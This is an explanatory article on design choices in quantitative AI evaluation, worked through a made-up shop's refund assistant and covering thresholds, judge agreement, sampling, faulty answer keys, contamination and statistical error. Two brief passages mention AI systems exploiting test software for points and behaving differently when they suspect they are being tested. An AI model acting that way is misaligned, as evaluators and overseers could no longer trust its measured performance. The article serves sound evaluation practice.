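# Design choices in quantitative AI evaluation: judges, rubrics, test sets and pass thresholds

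## The parts of an evaluation and the decision it serves

A quantitative AI evaluation measures an AI system's performance as a number. An evaluator runs the system on a set of tasks, has a person or an automated judge score the results against written criteria, and adds up the scores. If a decision depends on the result, the evaluator also compares the total with a threshold set beforehand. AI developers use these evaluations when deciding whether a model is fit for release, and firms and public bodies use them when deciding what to buy.

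People choose everything that goes into an evaluation's final number, even though it looks objective: the tasks and how many there are, the criteria, the judge, how good a single result must be, and how often the system must reach that standard. The effect of each choice depends on the others. A lenient judge with a high pass mark may pass the same systems as a strict judge with a low one, so nobody can tell whether a pass mark of 85% is demanding without knowing how the judge scores.

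An invented online shop has a refund assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and then pays or declines. An employee currently approves every decision before money moves, and the shop wants to know whether the assistant may act without that review. The shop has written 200 test cases (40 scenarios with 5 variants each) and run the assistant once on each. Another language model judged the results and passed 88% of them. Before the test, the shop had set a minimum pass rate of 85%, based on how many wrong decisions it could tolerate.

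### One attempt, from input to verdict

A *case* is one item in the test. It consists of an input, any environment the system needs, and a statement of what counts as success. In one of the shop's cases, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago. The environment consists of a copy of the order database, a refund policy that covers damage for thirty days, and tools for checking the customer's identity, paying a refund and sending a confirmation. The system succeeds if it returns the $60 to the person who paid it and gives an explanation that matches the policy. The 200 cases together are the *test set*.

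An *attempt* is one run of the assistant on one case. A language model's output varies from run to run, so another attempt at the kettle case could go differently. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which is the full record of messages, reasoning and tool use, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic also points out that these tests measure a model together with the software that connects it to its tools. The shop's result therefore applies to the whole assistant, and could change if the shop rebuilt the tools but kept the same model.

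Next the *judge* scores the attempt. A judge can be program code, a person or a language model (a *model judge*), and it applies a *rubric*, the written criteria with any scales and weights. Anthropic calls the judge a grader, the case a task and the attempt a trial, and outlines a refund test, similar to the shop's, that uses several judges. A language model checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. Code checks that the refund went through and was no more than $100, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. Anthropic combines these judges to illustrate the available methods, and says that in practice tests of conversational agents rely mostly on model judges, because many requests have more than one acceptable answer. The shop also relies mostly on a model judge,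 and gives it the transcript, the final state of the database and the rubric.

The *case threshold* turns the judge's scores into a pass or a fail. Suppose the assistant refunds the $60 and explains itself well but never checks who is writing. The case fails if the rule requires every criterion to be met, but it may pass if the rule requires only 80% of the weighted points. Anthropic lists both kinds of rule, and mixtures of them, as normal practice.

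The *pass rate* is the share of cases that pass, here 176 of 200, or 88%. The *overall threshold* is the pass rate the system must reach, here 85%, or 170 cases. The two thresholds are easy to confuse because teams often write both as percentages. The 80% in the kettle example is a share of points within one attempt, while the 85% is a share of cases. The assistant clears the overall threshold by six cases, but that does not settle whether the shop should stop reviewing the assistant's work, because the margin is thin, the judge makes mistakes, and the pass rate does not show how much harm the 24 failures would have done.

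### Working back from the decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting with the decision an evaluation will serve rather than with the test cases, which can be easy to collect. The paper comes from the security company Pattern Labs and discusses tests for dangerous capabilities. A test that misses a real danger can lead to a reckless release, while one that is too strict holds back a useful system, and people may stop believing it by the time a real risk turns up.

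In their procedure, the evaluator first establishes which decision the result will inform and who will make it, then describes how harm could occur, identifies the abilities that would make a critical difference to someone trying to cause it, and sets the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. In their worked example, a decision maker must allow or forbid an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The details of this decision make some tests unnecessary. The decision maker cares about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluator doesn't need to write a nuclear scenario. The worry is about insiders, developers who already work at the facilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to test skill at scouting a target from outside either. The remaining ability is moving from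 machine to machine inside a network while running malicious code, and a possible threshold is doing so with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

Gekker and colleagues set three requirements for a threshold. Evaluators must be able to measure it easily, crossing it must make the harm more likely, and experts looking at the results should agree on whether the system has crossed it. They insist that people debate the threshold during design. Once everyone at the shop knows that the assistant scored 88%, a manager who wants to save on staff can find grounds for a threshold of 85%, and a manager who fears fraud can find grounds for 90%. This is practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues leave experimental validation to future work, but the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to cybersecurity.

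The shop is deciding whether to remove the employee who now catches mistakes, so the evaluation should focus on the harms that employee prevents, which are refunds to people who aren't entitled to them, refusals to people who are, and refunds of the wrong amount. The test cases must give the assistant chances to make those mistakes, and the judge must be able to detect them. If the shop only wanted the assistant to draft decisions for an employee to approve, it could accept a lower pass rate and give more weight to whether the drafts save time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate to replace one. The 90% is an illustration and isn't based on an estimate of harm, so it doesn't show that the shop's 85% is inadequate, but it does show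 that the accuracy needed depends heavily on what happens after the assistant answers.

AI 800-2 is a draft guideline on automated benchmarks, which are test sets that software runs and scores, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Under the draft, as Smith reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), evaluators should specify both how they intend to use the measurements and what underlying capability they are assessing. They should then document whether each benchmark measures that capability directly or only serves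 as a proxy. Evaluators need to know the intended use, such as deciding whether to drop human review, to judge how good is good enough, and the capability, such as refund handling, to decide what the cases should contain.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST's list of AI updates in early December 2026 shows no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list is incomplete. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also cites the initial public draft. The network, which joins public AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, similarly says that an evaluation's purpose shapes every later choice, from the benchmarks to the scoring and the report. Another NIST draft (2026), the TEVV-Athlon framework for organisations that want to build their own assessments, also starts with purpose. According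 to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, organisations using it state their objectives before they decide what to measure or how.

### The same 88% under four decisions

Suppose the shop were choosing between its assistant and a rival product. The 88% would help with that choice only if the rival had run on the same cases, and the International Network says the criteria, rubrics and judges must also stay the same when evaluators compare systems. A judge that is somewhat too lenient does limited harm here, provided it is equally lenient to both. The shop doesn't need an overall threshold either, but it does need cases hard enough to separate the two products. If both pass 99% of the cases, the test set can't show much about which is better, and evaluators call it saturated.

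An engineer who wants to find out what the assistant can do would read 88% as a sign that the test is becoming too easy to show further improvement. Anthropic calls this kind of test a capability evaluation and advises teams to start with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate starts low and has room to rise. The engineer may also rework the prompts and settings to get the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. Elicitation is legitimate for measuring the most the system can do, but the result predicts everyday performance poorly if the deployed assistant runs with other settings.

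A pass rate of 88% would be alarming in a regression evaluation, which checks that a system still handles what it handled before. Anthropic says this rate should be close to 100%, so that any drop indicates something is broken. Once a team has improved its agent until it passes nearly all of a capability evaluation, Anthropic says those cases can "graduate" into a regression evaluation that the team runs continuously. The kettle case, for example, may be difficult for the agent at first and later become a routine check after each change to the software.

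The shop is using the score as a release gate, so its absolute level matters. A lenient judge directly inflates the score, because every bad refund it passes counts toward the 85%. Test conditions also matter more than they would for ranking products. The assistant should run with the prompts, tools and policy it will have in service, and the cases should resemble what customers send. A test set that ranks two products correctly can still be useless as a gate, for instance if all its cases are much easier than the real queue.

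### Reliability and validity

If the shop repeated the whole evaluation tomorrow with nothing changed and got 79%, it would have a problem with *reliability*, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. Vague wording is a common cause. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it, and warns that vague rubrics also make model judges inconsistent.

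*Validity* is how well a measurement captures the quality the evaluator wants to know about. A measurement can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If the shop replaced its model judge with code that searches the assistant's last message for the words "your refund has been processed", the code would always return the same verdict on the same message. But it would pass an assistant that wrote those words without issuing a refund, and fail one that rightly declined a fraudulent claim. This weakness would matter in practice. The Princeton researchers examined agents' full transcripts on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested. They note that final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this.

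(The Princeton comment uses "reliability" for something else, namely whether the AI system itself behaves consistently and fails safely. The two can come apart: a steady measurement may show that an assistant is erratic.)

Evaluators often split validity further. Construct validity is whether the test measures the concept it claims to measure, which for the shop is the correct use of its refund policy. External validity is whether results under test conditions carry over to the real world, which for the shop means next month's customers. Poor construct validity can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy while solving a flight-booking problem from τ-bench's successor, and came up with a better solution for the user. The test as written scored this as a failure.

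*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find validity problems, including brittle or incomplete checking programs and test software that a system can exploit for points. According to the International Network, automating scoring also causes validity problems by leading evaluators to measure qualities that a machine can score easily instead of the ones they set out to measure. The Network recommends treating automation as a design choice in its own right and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

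### Correlation and kappa

To measure how closely two judges agree, the shop can have both score the same attempts. For graded scores, say from 1 to 5, a common measure is the *correlation*, which is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the scores rise and fall together. A constant gap between the judges does not affect it. If Judge A gives four attempts 2, 3, 4 and 5 and Judge B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 although the judges never give the same score. Judge B shows *severity*, a steady tendency to score lower than a reference. The opposite tendency is *leniency*. The gap does not change how the attempts rank, but it can change the result of a release gate. With a case threshold of 4, Judge A passes two attempts and Judge B passes one.

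With pass or fail verdicts, the obvious measure is the share of cases on which the judges agree, but that share flatters judges who pass nearly everything. Suppose Judge A is the shop's model judge, which passed 176 of the 200 attempts, and Judge B is another model judge that also passes 176. They agree on 180 attempts, or 90%:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 166 | 10 | 176 |
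| **Judge A fails** | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Total** | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Two judges who handed out passes blindly, each to 88% of the attempts, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass an attempt with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744 and both would fail it with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144, which makes an expected agreement of 0.7888. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

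kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two judges, kappa is (0.90 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1112 / 0.2112, or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By chance alone, the judges would agree on about 158 of the 200 attempts. They agreed on about 22 of the remaining 42. The 90% agreement rate hides how often they disagree about failures, which are what the shop most needs to find. In the table, Judge B fails only 14 of the 24 attempts that Judge A fails.

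Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as on the judges. If both judges passed half of the attempts and still agreed on 90%, the expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from an easy and a hard test set are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to publish the table along with the coefficient. Agreement between judges is also evidence only of reliability, because two model judges with the same blind spot could reach a kappa close to 1 while both pass a polite message about a refund that never arrived.

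## Choosing the test cases

The shop's 88% result comes from 200 test cases. Whether it also holds for next month's customers depends on how the shop chose those cases. The shop has to define the population of situations the result should apply to, find sources of cases, decide how many of each kind to include, and check every case before using it.

The population here is every refund request that the assistant will handle without review. Writing this down helps because evaluators can easily end up measuring a narrower population. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they drew on. Such exclusions can look harmless. For example, recommendation benchmarks keep only the users and products with enough recorded interactions, so their scores are weak evidence of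 how well a system serves new customers.

### Sources of cases

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures, which they can find in bug reports and support requests. The shop can also use the decisions its employee has corrected. These cases are realistic, but people notice some failures more than others. A customer who is wrongly refused will probably complain, while one who receives an undeserved $60 probably won't. A set made up only of past failures also can't show how often the assistant fails, because it leaves out the requests that went well.

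Usage logs are the best guide to the mix of requests because they show what customers ask and how often. But they don't include correct answers. The shop's logs contain the employee's decisions, some of which are wrong, so someone has to work out the right outcome for each request. A random sample of the logs can also miss rare events. If one request in 200 comes from an organised fraud ring, a sample of 200 will contain no such request more than a third of the time. Logs also cover only past requests, and fraudsters may change their methods once they learn that nobody is checking.

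Experts can write the cases that the logs lack, including frauds that nobody has tried yet. Their choices reflect what they know and what is easy to check. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. They acknowledge that the topics depend partly on whom the organisers knew, and that hard problems with checkable answers are easier to find in some fields, such as quantum field theory, than in others. Experts may also write puzzles instead of realistic tasks. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* (2024) gives the example of cybersecurity competitions, where many tasks resemble riddles and are hard to connect to real risks.

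Automated tools can generate test cases in large numbers. The shop made the variants of each scenario by changing details such as prices, dates and wording. This is a good way to test boundaries, such as claims made on days 29, 30 and 31 when the limit is thirty days. But one mistake in the generator can affect many cases. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether AI systems apply written rules correctly. One of them, OpenExempt, tests whether systems can work out how much of a bankrupt person's property the law protects from creditors. Its program calculated that one exemption could protect at most $4,450 of a car's value, but its final answer protected the full $8,200 under the same exemption. Conflicts of this kind affected 33 of the 100 cases in that part of the benchmark. Rerunning the program could not have exposed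 the problem, because it gave the same values each time.

### Sampling and the mix of cases

Since each source has gaps, evaluators usually combine several, and the resulting mix won't match real use unless they control it. They can divide the population into *strata*, groups of similar cases, and decide how many cases to take from each. The shop used four:

| Type of request | Correct decision | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
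|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward valid claim | Refund in full | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Valid claim for part of an order | Refund that part | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Honest claim that the policy doesn't cover | Refuse | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Dishonest claim, such as invented damage | Refuse | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| **All cases** | | **200** | **176** | **88%** |

The overall pass rate is the average of the four rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the cases. Suppose that 70% of last month's requests were straightforward, 15% concerned part of an order, 10% fell outside the policy and 5% were dishonest. With those weights, the pass rate is

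0.70 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.10 × 85% + 0.05 × 75% = 92.25%.

The assistant and the verdicts are the same, and only the weights have changed:

| Mix | Straightforward | Part of an order | Not covered | Dishonest | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's requests | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 92.25% |
| The test set | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 88% |
| A wave of fraud | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 84% |

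The assistant comfortably passes the 85% threshold on last month's mix of claims but falls below it during a wave of fraud. The shop added extra dishonest claims to the test set because last month's mix would have given it only ten. It can correct for the extra claims by reweighting the results, as long as it knows the real share of each type of claim.

The shop should publish the rate for each stratum along with the total, since the 92.25% total doesn't show that the assistant failed a quarter of the dishonest claims. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. A skin cancer app claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported it could score about as well.

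Reweighting can't help with requests that are missing from the test set altogether. Suppose 20% of customers send photographs of the damage and none of the 200 cases includes one. If the assistant passes 92.25% of the other requests, its overall pass rate is

0.80 × 92.25% + 0.20 × (pass rate on requests with photographs).

This falls below 85% if the assistant passes fewer than 56% of the requests with photographs. Li uses the same kind of calculation to find how differently two systems would have to perform on the missing part of a benchmark for their ranking to reverse. The calculation shows how much a gap in the test set could matter, but the shop still has to test some requests with photographs to find out whether it does.

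Stratifying also gets harder as the number of relevant properties grows. If the shop wanted to cover its four types of request in three languages, for two payment methods and for both new and returning customers, it would need 48 strata, with about four cases in each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers often only match the proportions for each property separately. A test set can then have the right shares of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to reveal poor performance for them.

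### Cases where the system should hold back

If the shop had tested only valid claims, the assistant would have passed 112 of 120, or 93%. A program that refunded every request in full would have passed all 80 straightforward claims but only 40% of the whole test set, because it would have failed every case that called for a partial refund or a refusal.

A team that tests only whether a model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic ran into this problem when it developed web search for its Claude assistant. It therefore included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Striking the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

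Pairs of similar cases are particularly useful for this. The shop could pair the customer whose kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago with one who reports the same damage after forty-five days. An assistant that always pays will fail one of the two cases, and so will one that always refuses. The shop should also include honest customers who look suspicious, perhaps because they have recently moved house, or it may reward an assistant for refusing anyone unusual.

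### Ambiguous and impossible cases

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked "about a month ago", the shop has a thirty-day limit on refunds, and the order database has no delivery date. One expert might give the refund and another might ask for the date. To find ambiguous cases like this, the shop can have two people who know the policy decide each case separately, using exactly what the assistant will see. If they disagree, the shop should rewrite the case or drop it. In the kettle case, it could add the delivery date or count a request for the date as a success.

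Some benchmarks contain test cases with identical inputs but conflicting reference answers. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of such cases in PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a system can judge if an agent's actions broke a policy. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore get at least 61 of the benchmark's 11,545 test cases wrong.

A test case may also depend on a requirement that is missing from the system's instructions. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the system had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. The evaluation group METR found tasks in its own test set in which agents were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

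Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution* for each case, a known correct result that passes every check. For the kettle case, this could be a short script that checks the customer's identity, refunds $60 and sends a suitable explanation. If the judge fails the script's work, either the case or the judge is faulty. If the work passes, the shop knows that the case is solvable.

A case that a strong model fails every time is equally suspect. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts, the usual cause is a broken case. Over that many attempts, a model will sometimes succeed at a task just beyond its usual ability, whereas a missing file or an impossible requirement makes every attempt fail. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results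 that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a checker that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

Still, a 0% pass rate is a reason to inspect a case before deciding whether to delete it. All five agents in TheoPhysEval failed a problem that asked them to find the equation behind a curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the wording, but they kept the problem because researchers also have to make sense of imprecise data.

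### Wrong answer keys

A clear test case can still have a wrong answer in its key. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, models calculate what a taxpayer owes. In one case, a line of the form requires the taxpayer to subtract 8,192 from 7,102 and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key entered −1,090. This gave the taxpayer a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form and correctly answered that the taxpayer owed $703 would be marked wrong. Restoring the missing rule changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

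Experts make such mistakes too, and these errors matter more as models improve. In TheoPhysEval, the best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked them with the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case the agent's answer matched the corrected solution. They have published the problems on Hugging Face.

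Errors on this scale are common in difficult test sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to recheck problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt. In three benchmarks based on public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model and the other 148 to faulty questions, wrong answer keys or grading that rejected correct answers.

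The physicists' most informative comparison uses CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems. They repaired 29 problems and removed one, and the model's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. This rise is harder to interpret, because removing failed questions raises a score even if the model answers no additional question correctly. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116 questions.

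Rechecking only the failures also creates a bias, since it can raise a score but never lower it. The shop's cases often come down to paying or refusing, so the assistant could easily pass by giving the same wrong answer as the key. This is less of a risk in physics, where a wrong calculation is unlikely to match a wrong key. The shop should therefore recheck a random sample of the 176 passes as well as the 24 failures.

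### Keeping only the cases that models fail

To avoid saturated test sets, many developers keep only the cases that current models fail. This concentrates broken cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate cases are broken, and a model passes 95% of the others. It will fail the 20 broken cases and 49 sound ones. Keeping only these 69 cases raises the share of broken ones from 2% to 29%.

Keeping only the cases that an assistant fails also distorts comparisons. Suppose assistants A and B both always pass the same 800 of 1,000 candidate cases and have an even chance on each of the other 200, so each passes about 90% overall. The shop runs A once and keeps the 100 or so cases that A fails. A has scored 0% on this set by construction, while B will score about 50%. If the shop runs A again, A will also score about 50%, because it has an even chance on each of these cases. Results selected for being extreme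 tend to be less extreme when measured again, which is called *regression to the mean*. An engineer who had changed A's instructions between the two runs might credit the change with a 50-point gain.

Using several models to choose the cases reduces the problem. Li studied this with stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, by keeping the tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. When a task is on the borderline, a panel member's failure keeps it in the set and a success removes it, so taking part can only hurt the member's score. The average penalty was 4.07 points with a panel of eight models and 0.39 with 96. Li also scored panel members on reworded versions of the tasks, using answers that had played no part in the selection. Only 31–34% of the penalty remained, as one would expect if much of it came from regression to the mean. The remaining penalty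 presumably reflects lasting weaknesses of the panel members.

It is less clear how often this changes which model ranks first. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang et al., 2021) filtered language-understanding test sets against one model at a time, and the models' order depended on which model was used as the filter. On two of the sets, filtering against strong models also left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, close enough that a few answers could change a model's rank. But when Li compared three published subsets of coding benchmarks with the full sets, no pair of systems clearly changed places.

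Even where the ranking holds, the pass rate on such a set doesn't directly measure how well a model serves ordinary customers. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise, but didn't exclude problems for being solvable by an AI, because they wanted the set to represent real research problems.

### Contamination

*Contamination* occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new cases. This is hard to avoid with public material. For example, the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source software that many companies use for training, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the leading models could reproduce some of the original human-written fixes. The set also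 had faulty tests, although three experts had reviewed each problem. In an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions.

One remedy is to keep the cases secret. NIST has started a programme for this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the *AITE Overview*, organisations can submit unpublished data with a task, and developers can volunteer their models for testing on it. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores without releasing the data. The first three tasks are controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons), with 641 test items; checking variants in human genomes, with 10,000; and recognising public safety emergencies in images, with 3,000.

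The programme is still small. It launched with results from a single model and will accept only a very limited number of tests and models in its first phase, according to the road map NIST (2026) published on July 24. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Secrecy prevents contamination, but it doesn't make a test representative, and it makes errors harder for outsiders to find. When Ansari and colleagues audited CritPt, a physics benchmark, they couldn't obtain the official solutions, so their experts had to derive the answers themselves.

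Developers can also replace old cases with new ones, but this work is continuous because new sets age quickly. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Changing existing cases often takes less work than writing new ones. Many contributors to TheoPhysEval took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters so that nobody could guess the new answer from the published one. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) combines 63 problems that ask for a published physics result with 43 that change the theoretical conditions and ask what follows. The changes have to be substantial. The company Irregular suggests that connecting the new version to the old one should be harder than solving the new one,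 but admits that this is difficult to verify.

The shop's cases are private, so tuning by its own engineers is more likely to distort the pass rate than training data is. If they adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes the 200 cases, the pass rate will no longer predict how it handles new requests. The International Network recommends using separate cases for tuning and for the final result, and suggests reserving 20–30% for the final result as a starting point. The shop would have to keep all five variants of a scenario in the same set, or it would test the assistant on near copies of the cases its engineers had used for tuning.

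Even when test cases are new and secret, models now often suspect they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. This makes test results weaker evidence of how models behave in real use.

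## How many cases and repeated runs are needed

The shop could have written 200 other equally realistic cases, and its assistant would probably not have passed exactly 176 of them. The 88% is an estimate of the assistant's average pass rate across all the cases the shop might have written. Statistics can show how far off this estimate is likely to be, and whether adding new cases or repeating the same ones would improve it more.

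### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose each case scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a randomly drawn case passes with probability p. Its score then has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The shop doesn't know p, so it uses the observed rate, which gives a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. With this many cases, the average is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The *95% confidence interval* is therefore 88% ± 4.5 points, or about 83.5% to 92.5%, which extends below the shop's threshold of 85%.

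*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. Its formulas treat the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population. The shop wrote its cases instead of drawing them at random, so the resulting confidence interval is trustworthy only to the extent that the cases are representative. The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

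The shop can rearrange the formula to find how many cases it needs. For a margin of 3 points either way, it needs 1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.03², or about 451 independent cases. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many, about 1,803. Results for a single type of request are much less certain than the overall result. The assistant passed 30 of the 40 dishonest claims, or 75%, with an interval of about 62% to 88%.

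### Variants of the same scenario

These calculations assume 200 independent cases, but the shop wrote 40 scenarios with five variants each. If the assistant misunderstands the rule on cracked kettles, it will probably fail several variants of that scenario, so a fifth variant adds less information than a new scenario would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. For groups of m cases in which any two scores have correlation ρ,

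design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 cases then carry as much information as 200 / 2.2, or about 91, independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*, and it widens the interval to between 81.3% and 94.7%. Other correlations give quite different answers:

| Correlation between variants | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
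|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 83.5% to 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 | 82.7% to 93.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 91 | 81.3% to 94.7% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 | 77.9% to 98.1% |

Writing more variants soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size for 40 scenarios cannot exceed 40 / 0.3, or about 133, however many variants the shop adds. The shop would need 451 scenarios with one case each, or about 199 with five cases each, to get a margin of 3 points.

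The shop can estimate the effect of grouping from its own results. Miller's clustered standard error starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of cases in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1 / n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the overall pass rate, and the sum counts each pair of variants in both orders. Each time a pair is counted, it adds 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 if both variants fail and subtracts 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.11 if one passes and the other fails. So the sum is large when failures cluster in a few scenarios.

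Miller applied this formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. At that ratio, 900 questions give about as much information as 100 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

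Evaluators can get a similar result by resampling. The shop would draw 40 scenarios at random from its 40, allowing repeats and keeping each scenario's variants together, and then calculate the pass rate. It would repeat this thousands of times, and the spread of these pass rates would show the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrased questions, resampling each question with all its paraphrases.

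### What repeated attempts can and cannot reduce

The shop ran its assistant once on each case. Running it several times would reduce run-to-run noise, which comes from the assistant passing a case on one attempt and failing it on another. It would not reduce the luck of which cases the shop happened to write. Miller separates the two. With n independent cases and K attempts at each,

variance of the pass rate = (variance between cases + variance within cases / K) / n

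Only the second term shrinks as K grows. Miller gives an example in which the probability of passing a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Two attempts at each question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

The gain from repeating runs can be much smaller. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of several agents on 87 tasks. For an agent called Sonnet, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so unlimited repeats would have removed only 22% of the total variance. If the shop's results split in the same way, and its cases were independent, five attempts at each of the 200 cases would narrow the margin from 4.5 points to 4.1. Running 1,000 different cases once each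 would take the same number of attempts and narrow it to 2.0.

Repeats are still useful for finding unreliable behaviour. Sonnet passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.) Results on individual tasks can vary even when the overall score is steady. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of a coding agent gave an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet the agent passed the formal checks every time on only 15 of the 32 test points. It failed every time on one, and results on the other 16 varied.

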